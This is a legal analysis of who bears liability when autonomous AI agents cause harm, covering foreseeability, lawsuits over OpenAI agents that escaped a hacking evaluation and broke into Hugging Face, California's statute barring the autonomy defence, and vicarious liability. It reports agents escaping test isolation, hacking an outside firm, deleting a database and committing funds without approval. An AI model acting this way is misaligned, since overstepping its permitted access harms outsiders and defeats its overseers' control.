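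A court looking for the same technical cause would not find Anthropic's incidents similar to OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, while Anthropic's were never properly isolated. But a laboratory could guard against both by having someone independently check, before and during a hacking test, that the agents cannot reach outside systems. By mid-September, a laboratory that skipped this check would have struggled to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

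Disclosure dates can mislead because a company may disclose in August something that happened in the spring. Anyone who ran their test before OpenAI's July announcement could not have learned of the risk from it. To prove foreseeability for those earlier tests, a claimant would have to rely on evidence from the company's own logs and previous tests.

The false police tip is harder to fit into the sequence. A false accusation can lead to an arrest or ruin someone's reputation, which is a different kind of harm from a stolen password. The break-ins would give notice of it only if a court described the risk as agents doing things to outsiders without permission, and that description is too broad for a developer to know what to fix.

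Anthropic had much closer notice from its own testing. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document of test results published in May 2025, reported that the model sometimes contacted the media or law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing when test scenarios gave it access to a computer and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information, and a false tip is a fairly obvious example.

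### Whether it matters that these were tests

A laboratory can fairly say that it runs hacking tests to make its models safer. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. A jury should give weight to the value of such tests if the claimant argues that the laboratory should never have run them. That value matters much less if the claimant argues that the laboratory should have isolated the tests better, because it would still have learned nearly everything it wanted to know.

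Doing research does not remove the duty of care to outsiders. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), an English judge considered a claim that a virus had escaped from a laboratory and infected nearby cattle. He accepted that the institute would owe a duty to the cattle's owners, but auctioneers who lost business when the markets closed could not recover their losses. A hacking test makes harm easier to foresee because its purpose is to measure how well a model can break into computers.

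The testing context matters more when a claimant cites one of these incidents as notice of a danger in a finished product. OpenAI points out that the models in the July incident lacked the safeguards it puts on its products. If a bank's customer-service agent hacked into a supplier, the developer could reasonably argue that a hacking test of a model without safeguards was too different to be a warning. The supplier would do better to rely on the spreadsheet task of 8 May, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything.

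### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than for negligence. That law lets people challenge unlawful or unfair business practices.

LASST bases its claim that OpenAI acted unlawfully on the state's computer-access statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused others to, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also calls it unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following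 Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

LASST's account of what OpenAI knew comes largely from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual filters and restarted them two days after it shut down the compromised tool. LASST also alleges that OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, adds that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

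LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not give private claimants. Hugging Face could seek damages under the computer-access statute as the owner of the systems, but it is not a party to the case. An OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at its first stage, and the court had not ruled on the claims.

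LASST may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST counts as its loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this argument. The court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to the insurer's policy. But the court did not count time spent preparing a lawsuit, so OpenAI will probably ask whether the briefings served that purpose.

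### Foresight and knowledge

The computer-access claim requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly", while in negligence it is enough that OpenAI should have foreseen a break-in. If OpenAI's staff had thought on 7 July that there was a one-in-five chance of agents getting out again and attacking someone, restarting the tests would probably have been careless. But that belief would not amount to knowing that an attack was happening.

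OpenAI writes that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and then contacted Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both versions, nobody at OpenAI knew about the access while it was happening. LASST therefore needs another way to prove knowledge, and the earlier incidents are important to each likely approach.

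It could argue that OpenAI knowingly caused the access by restarting agents it knew were prone to escape. This would make the warnings in May and June central to the case. The court would also have to accept that a company can knowingly cause a break-in without knowing it will occur, which is a generous reading of the statute.

LASST's allegation of wilful blindness avoids that difficulty but may require proof of deliberate avoidance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Under that test, the earlier escapes help to show that OpenAI thought another was likely. Deliberate avoidance is much harder to show, since OpenAI had monitoring in place, investigated the alerts and fixed what it found. Letting the test continue on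 27 June looks more like bad judgment than an effort to avoid knowing. A California court interpreting a state statute might apply a different test.

The most novel approach would be to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. LASST cites passages in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in which agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. California's new statute barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously does not obviously solve this problem, because LASST must prove knowledge before OpenAI needs a defence.

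Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two firms' trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known and expected. That program followed fixed instructions, so the comparison with a language model is loose. But if a California court took the same approach, it would examine what OpenAI's engineers knew when they set up and restarted the tests.

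### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

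If these figures are right, the undisclosed incidents gave notice to OpenAI but not to its competitors. A single escape that staff understood might be enough for notice. The figures do not show how likely an escape was, because they leave out the number of test runs. Eighty escapes in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 8%, while eighty in ten million would be one in 125,000. A court applying Hand's formula would need to know the number of runs and how serious each incident was.

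OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This reply may help OpenAI argue that escapes are hard to prevent, but it could weaken its position on foreseeability, because a reasonable laboratory would anticipate a danger that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI could answer that the others identified it only after July.

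### Published evaluations as evidence

AI companies often publish the results of their safety tests when they release a model. These results can be evidence of both care and knowledge. Running the test shows that the company looked for a danger, and a bad result shows that it knew about the danger from then on. Whether the results help the company or the plaintiff will usually depend on what the company did next.

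Ford's tests of the Pinto, a small car, are the best-known example of test results that hurt a company in court. They showed that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision at around 20 miles an hour. Ford could have reduced the danger with changes costing a few dollars a car, but sold the Pinto without them. After a collision and fire killed the driver and badly burned a thirteen-year-old passenger, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which a California appeals court upheld in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981).

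A developer that finds a problem, restricts the model and then releases it is in a much better position. Suppose its tests show that a model skips requests for confirmation in 2% of runs when a deadline is close. It adds a block outside the model that reduces the rate to 0.01%, and publishes both numbers. The patient can use the results to prove that the developer knew the agent might still cancel something without asking, but the developer can use them to show that it prevented 199 of every 200 failures. Companies that avoid testing for fear of producing evidence against themselves lack this evidence of care and may still have constructive notice.

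Publication can also give notice to other companies. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and expected them to keep up with published research. By analogy, a company that builds purchasing agents should read what its model's developer has published about how the model behaves under deadlines. It should probably also read what competing developers have found, at least where their models work in similar ways.

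General warnings are less useful. Hugging Face wrote that the July break-in matched an attack "the industry has been forecasting", according to Cyber Daily. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Both descriptions can be accurate, because people often predict a kind of event before it first happens. Given these forecasts, a laboratory should have tested for autonomous hacking and isolated its tests carefully. But it could not have learned from them that its agents would use a shared software tool to get out, which OpenAI's own staff learned in May.

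A general warning gives a company a reason to investigate, and the company has constructive notice of what it should have found by investigating. This argument can succeed against a developer, which has the staff and access to run tests, but it is weak against the kidney clinic, which cannot investigate a language model and would not be careless for failing to read a system card hundreds of pages long.

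## Whether the agent's own decision breaks the chain of responsibility

The agent, not anyone at the kidney clinic, decided to cancel the tubing contract. The company that built the purchasing system could argue that this decision, rather than the missing confirmation step, caused the patient's injury and was a superseding cause that ends the company's liability. The patient would rather treat the decision as the clinic's act, since the agent was doing the clinic's purchasing and a clinic is responsible for what its purchasing clerk does.

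The builder's argument has some basis in how courts treat people. When a person freely decides to commit a crime, courts often hold that person responsible rather than whoever supplied the means. But a victim can sue a criminal and can't sue an agent, which has no money or legal personality. If the agent's choices broke the chain of causation, a company could therefore reduce its liability by letting software make more of its decisions.

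### Autonomous acts in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce largely rejected the builder's argument in its July 2026 statement. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harms that AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce added that much would depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

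Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports two considerations behind this. An autonomous act resembles a human decision, which can break the chain of causation, as when a criminal stabs someone and the knife's manufacturer is not liable. But with AI there may be no other person whom a court could hold responsible. That alone does not justify holding the builder liable, because nobody is responsible for lightning either. The risk standard gives a better reason. A reasonable builder adds a confirmation step because agents sometimes choose badly, so a bad choice can hardly excuse a builder that left the step out.

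The phrase "highly likely" applies only to causation, so the patient must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and was careless. The Taskforce also thought that the developer of a general-purpose model would usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The patient therefore has a better claim against the company that built the purchasing system than against the one that trained the model.

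The scope of the exception is also arguable. Burges Salmon summarises it as covering unforeseeable harms, but the Taskforce's wording refers to acts. Suppose the clinic's agent emailed the tubing supplier posing as a health inspector to get a discount, and the alarmed supplier stopped its deliveries. The impersonation may be an unforeseeable kind of act, even though patients going without tubing is a foreseeable kind of harm. *Hughes* supports the patient, since only the kind of harm had to be foreseeable, but the builder would rely on the Taskforce's wording.

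According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable unless tort law develops further. The Taskforce's conclusion is therefore least secure for the most autonomous agents. Its statement does not bind judges, although Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

### California's section 1714.46

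California has dealt with the autonomy argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, has three clauses.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition easily covers agents and probably covers spam filters, so a defendant would gain little by arguing that its software was too simple to count.

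Clause (b) removes a single defence by barring a defendant "who developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". In the clinic case, the model developer, the system builder and the clinic would all lose this defence. The clause does not obviously cover a company that only supplied something the agent acted on. In the PocketOS incident, Railway hosted the database but had not developed, modified or used the coding agent that deleted it, so Railway could still argue that the agent caused the loss autonomously. That argument would probably fail anyway, because an undo period protects against any mistaken deletion.

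Clause (c) preserves any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The wording is odd because the defendant must prove an affirmative defence, whereas the claimant normally has to prove causation. The clause probably doesn't change who has to prove what. A developer can still show that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm, or that the harm would have happened anyway.

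Judges will have to separate the argument that clause (b) forbids from those that clause (c) allows. They could remove every reference to the agent's independence and check whether the argument still works. A developer would still have a defence if it argued that no available test would have revealed the behaviour, but not if it argued only that the agent decided by itself.

Clause (c) also lets a defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". An agent is not a person, and treating it as an entity would bring back the defence that clause (b) removes, which could reduce what victims recover. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 316* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety checks on its navigation software. A car using the software accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian's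 pain and suffering is worth $1 million, and each defendant pays only its own share of that sum, as California law generally provides. If a jury could assign 50% of the fault to the software itself, 30% to the software company and 20% to the carmaker, the pedestrian would collect only $500,000. If the jury must divide all the fault between the two companies in the same proportion, the software company pays $600,000 and the carmaker $400,000, so the pedestrian collects the full $1 million.

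TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and risk imposing strict liability. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The Senate later added clause (c). The California Assembly's final analysis notes this change but still describes the bill as seeking to rule out the argument that AI "acted unforeseeably". A court would normally follow the enacted words, which leave that argument available.

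California's position is therefore close to the Taskforce's. Under both, a company can't avoid liability merely because its agent acted autonomously, but it can if the harm was unforeseeable.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability would help the patient more, because the clinic would have to pay even if its managers had been careful. The leading American explanation of how far vicarious liability extends comes from *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn for repairs. A sailor came back drunk one night and, for no known reason, turned wheels on the dock's wall, which opened valves and flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and parts of the dock sank.

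The government argued that the sailor had not been trying to serve his employer. Judge Friendly held the government liable anyway, because an enterprise should pay for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and sailors returning from shore leave will sometimes damage things on their way to the ship. Liability did not require anyone to have foreseen that a sailor would turn those wheels. But Friendly thought the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking. Foreseeability still limits liability under this approach, but the claimant doesn't have to identify a precaution that the employer should have taken.

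Lior proposed extending the doctrine to AI in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She argued that AI is better compared to an employer's human agent than to a product or an animal, and that whoever is in the employer's position should be strictly liable for the harm. Under *Bushey*, the kidney patient would have a strong claim against the clinic. Bad purchasing decisions are a characteristic risk of handing purchasing to an agent, and in a clinic they can hurt patients.

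The usual objection to vicarious liability for an AI's actions is that a party can be vicariously liable only for a legal person who is liable for the harm, which AI cannot be. The Taskforce accepted this, as Mishcon de Reya explains. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law similarly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

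A legal system can attribute acts to one party without treating whoever performed them as a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that Roman masters were liable for business deals made by enslaved people, whom Roman law did not recognise as legal persons. The master was liable in full if he had ordered the deal, and otherwise up to the value of the fund he had given the enslaved person to manage. These rules covered commercial debts, not injuries.

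Vicarious liability also requires that the employee did something wrong, and that requirement is harder to drop. An employer is not liable for a clerk's reasonable mistake, so a court extending the doctrine to AI agents would need some way to judge the agent's conduct. It could consider whether a human who did the same thing in the same job would have been careless. A clerk who cancelled a clinic's order for dialysis tubing and accepted a three-week gap in deliveries would plainly have been careless. The comparison works less well for jobs that no human does, such as adjusting prices on a million products every few seconds.

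In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) argues that deployers should be liable for tortious harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment. He would recognise the machines as legal agents but not as legal persons. He worries that if the law treats them as ordinary products, it will treat harm from their unpredictable behaviour much like harm from a natural event, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

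The best case for some extension of vicarious liability to AI agents comes from comparing two clinics that make the same mistake. If a clerk carelessly cancels an order for tubing, the patient can recover from the clinic even if its managers did everything right, but if an agent cancels it, the patient has to prove that the managers were careless. A clinic could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent that makes the same mistakes. That is a poor rule, but fixing it would take a considerable change in the law, which judges may prefer to leave to legislatures.

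They would also have to decide who counts as the employer. The clinic gives the agent its tasks, but the developer trained it and can change its behaviour. A bad purchasing decision is a risk characteristic of the clinic's activities. If the agent had hacked into a supplier instead, that risk would be more characteristic of the developer's business than of the clinic's.

English law gives some patients another route. A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible for their safe treatment even if it gives the work to someone else. The Taskforce concluded that anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI, even if they were not careless in allowing its use. A&O Shearman adds that an NHS trust in this position could then seek a contribution from the developer. The Taskforce's conclusion may go slightly further than the cases. In *Woodland v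 Essex County Council* (2013), where a pupil suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors, Lord Sumption described the duty as applying where the third party had been negligent. A hospital might therefore argue that the patient must prove that the developer or another human was careless.

### Moffatt and Mobley

Two decisions about companies' responsibility for their software come up often in this debate, but neither established vicarious liability for AI.

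In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website which stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

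Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was only part of the website, and that Air Canada was liable for its own negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot itself had committed a wrong. Its decisions do not bind other courts.

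Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed. He sued the company for discriminating against applicants by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. She reasoned that if his allegations were true, employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could make Workday their agent under the discrimination statutes. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

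The "agent" in *Mobley* was Workday, not its software. The ruling decided only whether the complaint could go forward, not whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim on a preliminary basis. The earlier ruling may matter to AI developers because a supplier whose product makes decisions for its customers can be directly liable under these statutes, rather than only its customers being liable.

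Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because his complaint did not support a finding that Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving claims concerned discriminatory effects and did not require intent.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal claims require a particular state of mind, and when software acts without specific instructions, it may be that no human had it. The outcome can then depend heavily on whose knowledge the court examines, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore cryptocurrency case.

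In April 2017, a mistake at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and few offers were left on the exchange. When Quoine's system automatically closed some customers' positions, it bought ether for them from a trading firm called B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's programmer had set the high price in advance as a fallback for times when the exchange showed too few orders. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

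Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 knew. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades at the time, so the majority of the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. When he set the fallback price, he did not believe that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so B2C2 won.

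Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong.

B2C2's programmer chose the price himself, but no engineer chooses what a purchasing agent will offer a supplier. If courts follow the majority and look only for a human who expected the particular deal, they will often find none, and the company will benefit from not knowing what its agent would do. Lord Mance's approach suits agents better because a court can use the agent's logs to establish what information was available, then consider what a reasonable person would have concluded from it.

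That approach is less suitable for fraud or crime, where the law usually requires a guilty human mind. The Taskforce thought a false statement by a chatbot could amount to deceit only if a developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody has to review each message, but a human must be sufficiently involved in setting up the chatbot's aims or use.

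The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises a similar problem because it requires intentional access. Victims can sue for some kinds of loss, but only if they show a violation, so the intent requirement applies to civil claims as well as prosecutions.

A user who tells an agent to break into a particular account has the necessary intent. Federal criminal law also covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, even if the agent that carries it out cannot commit a crime. But a user who tells an agent to "make money", and learns the next day that it robbed a bank, did not intend to access the bank's computers.

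If the user instead checks the log at noon, sees that the agent is inside the bank's systems, and lets it continue until five, the user arguably had intent from noon onward, though not before. A company could try to avoid liability by never looking at its agents' logs. That would probably fail in a negligence claim, because the company would have constructive notice of what the logs contained. Under a statute that requires intent, it could work unless the court found wilful blindness, which is also one of the difficulties in LASST's case against OpenAI.

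Mukherjee and Chang propose using features of an AI system as evidence of human fault. They would treat the system's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then map how each person and system contributed to the harm and divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

The proxy for the standard of care is the most convincing, because people chose the safety design. The proxy for intent is much weaker. If an agent worked for three hours to get into a bank's computers, the log proves that it was pursuing access, but not that anyone at the company wanted it to. The log could help show that the company should have noticed. Using it to prove criminal intent would punish people for a state of mind they did not have.

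### When an agent departs from its instructions

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Yao uses the incident to illustrate a framework that assigns liability based on how the person and the agent were working together.

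He distinguishes three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning covers agents carrying out a person's goal and people following an agent's advice, so the table lists these two cases separately.

| Interaction | What happened | Closest existing rule | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controlled each step | Product defects and warnings | The supplier, if the tool was defective |
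| Planning, with the agent carrying out a goal | A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | Independent contractors | Whoever let the agent take risky steps unchecked, with a share for a user who knowingly allowed them |
| Planning, with a person following advice | The agent recommended something and a person did it | Professionals relying on consultants | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, or the person if they ignored clear warnings |
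| Autonomous drift | The agent replaced the person's goal with another | An employee's "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao would classify the step that caused the harm, not the whole incident. A court would use the log to determine whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the agent's permissions covered the step, and whether the step was high-risk and taken without confirmation. High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect third parties or have legal consequences.

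The Davos sponsorship counts as collaborative planning because paying for access was a way to get Heyneman into the event. Heyneman had authorised the goal but not a five-figure payment. Yao would therefore place responsibility first on whoever let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

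Drift is different because the harmful step no longer serves the user's goal. Yao compares it to the employment rule on detours and frolics. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for a coffee is on a detour, and the employer remains liable for the driver's accidents. A driver who takes the van to another city to visit a friend is on a frolic, and the employer usually isn't liable. Yao's example of drift is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, though the user never asked for this. He would free the user from responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a design without adequate checks.

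Many of the most surprising agent failures would not count as drift. The clinic's agent cancelled the tubing contract to cut costs, as the manager had asked. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database while trying to fix a problem with its assigned task, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test. Each harmful step served the goal a human had set. An action can be completely unexpected without departing from that goal, so the frolic rule would seldom apply.

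The comparison with employees also does not fully explain why the developer should be liable for an agent's frolic. When an employee goes on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent cannot be liable, so Yao places liability on the developer, but the employment rule does not require this. His real reason is that the developer could have built in a check, which would support a claim about the product's design without relying on the idea of a frolic. *Bushey* poses another difficulty, because the government had to pay even though the drunken sailor was serving no purpose of the Coast Guard.

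The contractor comparison fits Heyneman better than the clinic. Someone who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for how the contractor does the job, because they don't control it. Heyneman had little control over how his agent worked. A clinic has much more control if it sets its agent's permissions, connects it to the ordering system and decides when it must ask for approval. A court should therefore be slower to excuse the clinic on the ground that it only chose the goal.

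Yao's emphasis on logs is useful because a log can show whether anyone approved a step and what the agent was allowed to do. A log is less reliable evidence of why the agent acted, since the reasoning a model writes down may not match how it reached its decision. The defendant will also usually control the log. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective, which gives companies a reason to keep complete ones. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against real case outcomes.

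### How people judge an agent's role

Jurors may be more willing than lawyers to blame software. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American adults to read about a bank hack and rate everyone involved from 0 to 100. In the first of five experiments, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack into bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI higher than the user for causal role (80 to 42), blame (78 to 45), and ability to foresee the harm (68 to 38).

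The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI had decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI | Foresight: user | Foresight: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the hacking | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| To hack the bank, after the user asked for money | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| Both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

The AI's causal rating changed mainly when it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Jurors might therefore see an ordinary purchasing agent, which chooses only how to reach a goal, as the main cause of what it does.

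In the third experiment, the human and the AI swapped roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack a bank, participants rated the person's causal role above 90 and the AI's below 30. When the instruction was explicitly to hack the bank, they rated the human as the greater cause whether the human gave the order or carried it out. People evidently don't treat an AI's choice as quite the same as a human's, which gives some support to the law's refusal to let an AI's choice break the chain of causation the way a human's can.

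The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer released the AI despite security tests showing that it could attack banks. In the other, the developer had not run the tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for causality and blame in both versions. The user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. Still, the similar ratings offer little support for the idea that a company would look less culpable if it did not run tests.

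Adding the developer barely changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user. This could help a deployer at trial. If the clinic's lawyers emphasize the model developer's decisions, jurors may think the clinic less responsible, even though its conduct is the same.

How lawyers describe the technology could have a similar effect. In the fifth experiment, participants read about a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in the experiment that described a single AI. A deployer might therefore benefit from a detailed account of its agent's components, though the legal case against it would be the same.

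The experiments are an imperfect guide to real trials. Participants read a short story with no disputed facts, did not deliberate with anyone and received no instructions from a judge. They could also give everyone high ratings, whereas jurors dividing fault must assign shares that add up to 100%. Jurors can assign those shares only to people or companies, so they cannot leave most of the fault with the AI.

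The results suggest that section 1714.46 has practical value. Many participants were ready to see the AI as the main cause once it had chosen the means, and without the statute a defence lawyer could encourage jurors to do the same. Jurors may still see it that way despite the statute, but a judge could reduce the risk by telling them that the law does not treat the agent as a wrongdoer and that they must assess what each company did before the agent acted.

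## When another person's act comes between the system and the harm

Suppose the purchasing system had asked for approval before it cancelled the dialysis tubing, and the office manager had clicked "yes" without reading the request. The system builder could then argue that the manager had the last chance to prevent the injury, and that the manager's carelessness was a superseding cause.

This argument usually fails if the other person's carelessness was foreseeable. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) applies the risk standard to cases in which someone else's independent act also contributed to the harm. The defendant remains liable for any harm within the risks that made its own conduct careless. If a reasonable builder would have known that busy people approve requests unread, and would have made requests about medical supplies harder to approve that way, the manager's click is a risk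 the builder should have guarded against.

In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), New York's highest court held that a jury could find a contractor liable for failing to put an adequate barrier around a street excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into the site and hit a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. The court reasoned that the barrier was meant to keep cars out, and that it made little difference why this driver had lost control.

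Superseding cause is an all-or-nothing defence, and comparative fault makes it less necessary. Suppose the patient's losses total $1 million, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the builder and 70% on the clinic for its manager's carelessness. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the builder owes $300,000. If the judge treated the click as a superseding cause, the builder would owe nothing.

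A claimant's own carelessness also reduces the damages. In California, New York and Arizona, a claimant who was 70% at fault can still recover 30% of the loss, but many other states award nothing to a claimant who was more than half at fault. English judges make similar reductions. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Taskforce expects them mostly in commercial disputes, for example where a user ignored the supplier's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. A clinic suing the builder over its own losses would recover less because of the manager's click, but the click would not reduce the damages of the patient, who did nothing wrong.

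### Uber's safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

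| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
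| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, even as she walked into the car's path.

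Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the driver during that second. After the delay, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when braking within its limits could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only a fifth of a second before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Even that late, braking would usually have slowed the car enough for her to get out of its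 way.

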